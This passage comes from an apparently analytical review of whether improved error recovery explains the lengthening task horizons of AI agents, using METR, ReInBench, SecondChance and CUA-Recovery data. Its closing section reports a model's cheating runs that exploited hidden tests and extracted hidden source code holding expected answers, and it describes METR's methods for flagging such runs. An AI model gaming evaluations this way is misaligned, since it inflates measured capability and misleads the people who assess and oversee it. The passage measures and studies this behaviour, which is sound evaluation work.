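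Zhao also assumes that difficulty varies by the same amount at every length and that METR's logistic curve describes the single-run results. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found casts doubt on the second assumption. When Zhao replaced the logistic curve with a more flexible one, the intervals became too wide to show anything. The two releases share 155 tasks, so they do not independently confirm the result, and Zhao did not adjust for testing many models at once. The paper is new, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, which Zhao then checked.

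The reanalysis undermines the claim that agents get safer as a task goes on. It gives moderate support for a rising hazard in the leading models of 2025 and weaker support for one in the models of 2026. More direct evidence also suggests a rising hazard in some settings. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, accuracy per turn fell over time for models that did not use thinking, and in Rahman and colleagues' runs, one wrong step often followed another. But even a well-established rise would not show whether agents make more errors late in a task or repair fewer of them.

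### Experiments that could decide

Comparing different tasks more carefully would not be enough to show that length causes failure. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) measured the length of 120 tasks from six families by the number of actions in a reference solution. Eight models succeeded less often on longer tasks, but the paper notes that this does not prove length was the cause. The length of the agent's own run is a worse measure, because it also depends on how the agent behaves. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), one agent succeeded in 88.7% of web-research runs that ended within 20 actions and in 6.9% of those that took 61 to 100.

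Zhao recommends observing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs. Researchers could divide an eight-hour task at the points a person reaches after one, two and four hours, and score the work at each point with tests that the agent can't see. If an agent completes the one-hour version 90% of the time, a constant hazard predicts 66% for the four-hour version. A falling hazard with k = 0.6 predicts 79%, and a rising one with k = 2 predicts 19%. Researchers can detect differences this large with a modest number of runs per task.

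To separate the error rate from the recovery rate, researchers would also have to start runs from states that contain an error. They could place the same error after one hour of work and after four, and compare how often agents correct it. If the recovery rate stayed the same while the hazard rose, agents would be making more errors, whereas a falling recovery rate would mean that errors were getting harder to repair. Errors from the agent's own earlier runs would make a fairer test than invented ones. Repeating the test with the faulty steps removed from the conversation, but the damage left in the files, would show how much of the difficulty comes from the record of past mistakes.

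Comparing agents with humans requires a different study design, because people remember tasks they have already attempted. Each participant would have to attempt many different tasks so that researchers could estimate individual skill, and observers would have to mark errors and corrections in recordings of the work. An agent could then attempt the same tasks, with the same rules for what counts as an error.

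## Whether better recovery has lengthened task horizons

By the earlier formula, recovery speeds up horizon growth only if newer models leave a smaller share of their errors uncorrected than older ones. Researchers would need to measure that share for at least two generations of models on the same tasks. Success curves don't show it, and the Terminal-Bench study that found corrected errors in 71% of successful runs pooled models of roughly one generation. The closest comparison comes from agents that operate desktop programs.

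### Corrected errors in ReInBench

Duan and colleagues built a dataset called ReInBench from 1,259 recorded runs. In 986 of them, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 worked on 358 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent sees screenshots of a computer and controls its mouse and keyboard. In the other 273, an agent using GPT-5 carried out tasks on websites. The agents corrected 725 of their 1,403 errors (52%), with rates of 54.8% on the desktop and 32.8% on the web.

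For each error, the annotators wrote down what the screen or page would show if the error were fixed, and they counted a correction only once the record showed it. An error that came back counted as a new one, while several failed attempts to fix the same error counted once. Two models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, marked the errors independently. Three researchers then checked every label, though they could see what the models had written. The web records had no screenshots, so annotators could confirm fewer corrections there, which may partly explain the lower rate.

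In 172 of the 725 corrections, the agent gave no visible sign that it had noticed the error. Duan and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that keeps switching between two product pages without learning anything, then picks the product that meets the requirements. The median correction took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively.

Among the 727 runs that contained an error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they corrected every error, 20.6% of those where they corrected none, and 18.0% of those where they corrected only some. The last two rates are nearly equal, as we would expect if one uncorrected error is usually enough to make a run fail. But about a fifth of the runs with uncorrected errors succeeded, so some of those errors were harmless. 40% of the runs where every error was corrected still failed, so the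 annotators probably missed some errors, or the runs failed for other reasons. The gap between 60.0% and 20.6% also overstates the effect of correction, because errors on easy tasks are probably easier to correct.

After correcting one error in a run, agents corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents learn from the first correction. But that correction also shows that the agent can correct this type of error, which alone would produce a gap without any learning.

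### Two Claude models on the same desktop tasks

The counts for each model allow a rough split of the improvement into fewer errors and better recovery.

| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Corrected | Errors per run | Uncorrected errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 268 (45.6%) | 1.93 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 226 (65.9%) | 1.01 | 0.35 |
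| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 165 (60.9%) | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 66 (32.8%) | 0.74 | 0.49 |

Uncorrected errors per run fell about threefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Total errors per run fell by a factor of 1.9, and the share left uncorrected fell by a factor of 1.6, from 54.4% to 34.1%. On a logarithmic scale, fewer errors account for 58% of the improvement and better recovery for 42%. Duan and colleagues do not report this split, which is calculated from one pair of models.

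Under the constant-rate formula, a threefold drop in uncorrected errors on the same tasks makes the horizon three times as long. Anthropic released the two models about seven months apart, in February and September 2025, so the horizon would have doubled about every 135 days. If the newer model had made fewer errors but corrected the same share of them, the horizon would have doubled about every 232 days. Better recovery therefore seems to have sped up growth between these models. But the share of errors left uncorrected was halving only about every 320 days, and it would have to halve about every 156 days to explain all of the acceleration that METR has measured since 2024.

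Kimi K2.5 is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and made fewer errors, but it corrected a smaller share of them. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 43.8% of its errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64.4% and Kimi K2.5 corrected 52.7%. Fewer errors account for nearly three quarters of the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Kimi K2.5, so the 58–42 split could be particular to two models from one company.

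The 1.6 is also uncertain. Its 95% interval would run from about 1.35 to 1.9 if all errors were independent, but errors in the same run are probably related, which makes the interval wider. Duan and colleagues also dropped 56 of 360 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 21 of 360 by Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the annotations were incomplete or inconsistent. If runs with many errors were the hardest to annotate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more errors than the table shows.

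The table gives errors per run, not per step. A model that finishes a task in fewer steps has fewer chances to make errors, so part of the factor of 1.9 may come from shorter runs. A different scaffold or step limit could change either factor. The newer model may also make a different mix of errors. If it no longer made the errors that are hardest to repair, its recovery rate would rise even if it were no better at repairing any given error.

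These tasks differ greatly from METR's software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) found that horizons on OSWorld were about two years behind those for software and reasoning but doubled at a similar pace. The split on OSWorld may thus be relevant to growth elsewhere, but nobody has made the same count on METR's tasks.

### The same errors given to different models

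Researchers can remove the problem of a changing mix by starting several models from the same error, as Dokme and colleagues did in SecondChance. Without help, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol corrected 21% of errors and its GPT-5.4-mini corrected none. Even with repair guidance, GPT-5.4-mini corrected only 19%. But GPT-5.4-mini is a small model that ran with its reasoning switched off, while GPT-6.1-sol reasoned at low effort, so the difference between generations may be much smaller than these rates suggest.

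On the customer-service tasks without guidance, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the mistake in 74% of its runs. None of the other eleven models did so in more than 6%, and none of them corrected a single error. The models therefore seem to differ mainly in whether they notice the error and act on it. The open-weight models differed from one another mostly when they had guidance. Gemma-4-31B then completed 12% of recoveries and Qwen3.5-35B 9%, compared with 2% for the older and much larger Qwen3-235B and 3% for Llama-3.3-70B. For these models, newer training seems to have mattered more than size.

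A model can also do well at a task but recover poorly from errors. Qwen3.5-35B passed the customer-service benchmark's own test in 14 to 18 of 38 runs in each condition, but it corrected no errors without guidance. In the earlier ToolMaze comparison, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a much larger gain on fault-free tasks than in recovery.

Hu, Li and colleagues (*CUA-Recovery*, 2026) found the same separation in stronger models. Six agents, among them GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, attempted long tasks across several desktop applications. The researchers took 619 failed runs, found the decisive mistake in each, and restored the computer to its state 0 to 25 steps later. Agents then continued without being warned of the mistake. The mistakes were hard to see, since the median one surfaced only after 17 steps. No agent at any of the six delays noticed more than 44.0% of the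 mistakes, and none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks, even with three tries at each. When it started fresh, Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the tasks in MyPCBench, the benchmark that supplied the building blocks for the long tasks, but it noticed at most 18.5% of the mistakes in its own failed runs.

Every saved state came from a failed run, so these rates do not estimate r. The contrast for Kimi-K3 still shows that a high success rate is poor evidence that a model can find its own mistakes.

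Hu and colleagues also tested whether training in recovery makes an agent better at ordinary tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-35B on about 8,600 runs that each contained a real mistake, the faulty steps that followed, and a continuation that completed the task. The model itself wrote most of these continuations with the help of hints about the error, and the researchers then removed the hints from the training data. The table shows the effect.

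| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors noticed in saved states | 19.9% | 35.2% |
| MyPCBench tasks solved from a fresh start | 9.2% | 24.5% |
| Odysseys tasks solved from a fresh start | 24.1% | 34.9% |

The last two rows count a task as solved if at least one of three tries succeeded. These results are the best available sign that recovery training can lengthen the tasks an agent finishes. But the training runs also include examples of finishing long workflows, which alone could explain the gains. The workflows came from MyPCBench tasks, so the gain on Odysseys, a separate benchmark, is more informative. To isolate the effect of recovery training, researchers would have to compare this model with one trained on error-free runs of the same workflows.

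Recovery from injected errors also varies across models. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) simulated hardware faults by corrupting model outputs. Agents recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of malformed tool calls, depending on the model. They never recovered when the fault made the model repeat a single token until it reached its output limit, but only because the benchmark ended the run at that point. These rates compare models under the same kind of fault and don't show a trend over time.

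### Failed runs by GPT-4 and o1

The main evidence for the claim that newer models adapt better to mistakes comes from Kwa and colleagues, who read failed runs by GPT-4 and o1 and assigned each run one cause of failure.

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a failed action | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up early or submitting without a check | 8 | 16 |
| Faulty arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
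| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The fall from 12 to 2 is too large to be chance, and the examples show what changed. In a task that required debugging a little Python, a GPT-4 Turbo agent misplaced a backslash and repeatedly tried to fix the resulting syntax error until it gave up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made mistakes at first, inserting code in the wrong place and then producing indentation errors and duplicate functions with a command-line editing tool. After several failures, it rewrote the whole file instead, which worked.

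The scaffold may have contributed, though. The GPT-4 agent generated one command at a time and ran it. The o1 agent's scaffold generated six possible actions at each step, had the model score them twice, and ran the one with the highest average score. METR's researchers had chosen this scaffold because o1 seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from the environment. Having six options makes it easier for any model to avoid repeating an action.

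The second row is evidence against a general improvement in recovery. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task or submitting unchecked work, compared with a quarter of GPT-4's. An agent can't notice errors in work it doesn't check, so this obstacle to recovery may have remained even as another shrank. However, o1 had fewer failures overall, so the higher share doesn't necessarily mean that it skipped its checks more often.

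In other examples, newer models made fewer mistakes to begin with. GPT-3 could not follow the tool-call format even with instructions. GPT-4o sometimes wrote a script by sending one line per command, whereas o1-preview edited files without trouble. Asked for the tallest building in the world in 1972, GPT-4o considered only buildings completed that year, while o1-preview read the question correctly. Kwa and colleagues list these changes alongside adaptation to mistakes but do not estimate how much each contributed.

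### Progress where feedback is scarce

The most direct test would be to run several generations of models on the same tasks twice, once normally and once with command output and test results hidden. If better use of feedback had driven the growth in task horizons, the newer models' lead would shrink sharply when feedback was hidden. Limiting retries would be a weaker version of this test. Nobody seems to have run either test across model generations, so the evidence comes from tasks that differ in how much feedback they offer.

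Kwa and colleagues observed that agents struggle without clear feedback, based on two tasks that required guessing a hidden function that agents had to probe sparingly. Both tasks were among the hardest for their length. Agents also tended to wait for an error message before looking for information. In a task that came with API documentation, they typically guessed how to use the API and read the documentation only after a request failed.

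A lack of feedback lowers success, but it doesn't seem to have slowed progress. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work harder, such as mistakes that are difficult to reverse. Each additional feature went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than expected for the task's length. But on tasks under an hour, success rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 both in the half with fewer of these features and in the half with more. No task had more than 8 of the 16 features, though, and only some of the features concern feedback.

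In its comparison of domains, METR estimated horizons for science questions, mathematics problems and contest mathematics, which a model can answer without acting on an environment. In 2025, these horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months, while horizons on METR's own software tasks doubled about every four months. If better recovery from environment feedback were the main source of growth, horizons on software tasks should have pulled ahead of those on these closed problems, but as of mid-2025 they had not.

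Better recovery inside a chain of thought would lengthen horizons in both kinds of task, so the comparison can't rule it out. The comparison also relies on rough estimates of how long the tasks take people. For the contest problems, METR's author estimated how long test-takers should spend on each question. For many benchmarks he had only overall scores, so he had to assume the slope of the success curve. The doubling times for closed problems could easily be off by enough to hide a moderate difference.

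Self-driving improved most slowly, with Tesla's system doubling its horizon about every 20 months. A car can't undo a collision and try again, so the slow growth would be consistent with recovery playing a large role in other domains. But this evidence comes from one company's product in a physical domain, and that product differs from software agents in many other ways.

Better information can also raise the recovery rate with no change in the model. *Agent-Diff* (2026) tested nine models on 224 tasks in business software, with and without API documentation. Documentation raised the recovery rate by 21.3 percentage points for wrong parameters and by 20.8 points for faulty reasoning. Agents that had failed to attempt part of a task never recovered in either condition. A newer agent with better tools or documentation may therefore seem better at recovery than its predecessor even if the model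 has not improved.

### Compute, training and improper successes

Newer models may also do better because they use more computation. Kwa and colleagues gave agents large token budgets, and most models' success rates stopped rising well before the limit. METR still checks that each model's budget is sufficient, so larger budgets probably don't explain newer models' longer horizons. But reasoning models use more computation on each step, and a scaffold that compares six candidate actions multiplies it. The extra computation could help agents prevent errors, catch them, or both, and we can't tell which from success rates.

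Training on similar tasks is another possible explanation for longer task horizons. Kwa and colleagues think that the faster growth since 2024 could come from reinforcement learning that rewards agents for completing tasks. They think this training is more likely to raise the growth rate than lower it, but warn that the gain could be a one-time boost. In a later comparison, METR adds that benchmark tasks are easy to train on because they are cheap to run and score. METR keeps most of its own tasks private, so models are less likely to have seen them, but developers can still train models on similar tasks.

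Such training could still improve recovery, since rewarding an agent for finishing a task also rewards it for repairing its mistakes. Hu and colleagues' experiment shows that training can improve recovery. Whether recovery keeps improving matters for the forecast, because a one-time improvement would lengthen horizons only once.

Horizons can also grow because the scoring credits runs that satisfied the scorer improperly. METR looks for these runs with language models and keyword searches as well as by hand, and several people review the flagged ones before any rescoring. In June 2026, the treatment of such runs dominated its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) gives three versions:

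| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding the runs removed all data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR endorses none of the three figures. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

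The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. Better recovery contributed only about two thirds of one doubling between the two Claude models on the desktop tasks, so an undetected rise in cheating could outweigh a real change in recovery. It could also be mistaken for better recovery, because the model's exploits against hidden tests gave it extra feedback for correcting its work. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, so it did not need to recover from errors.
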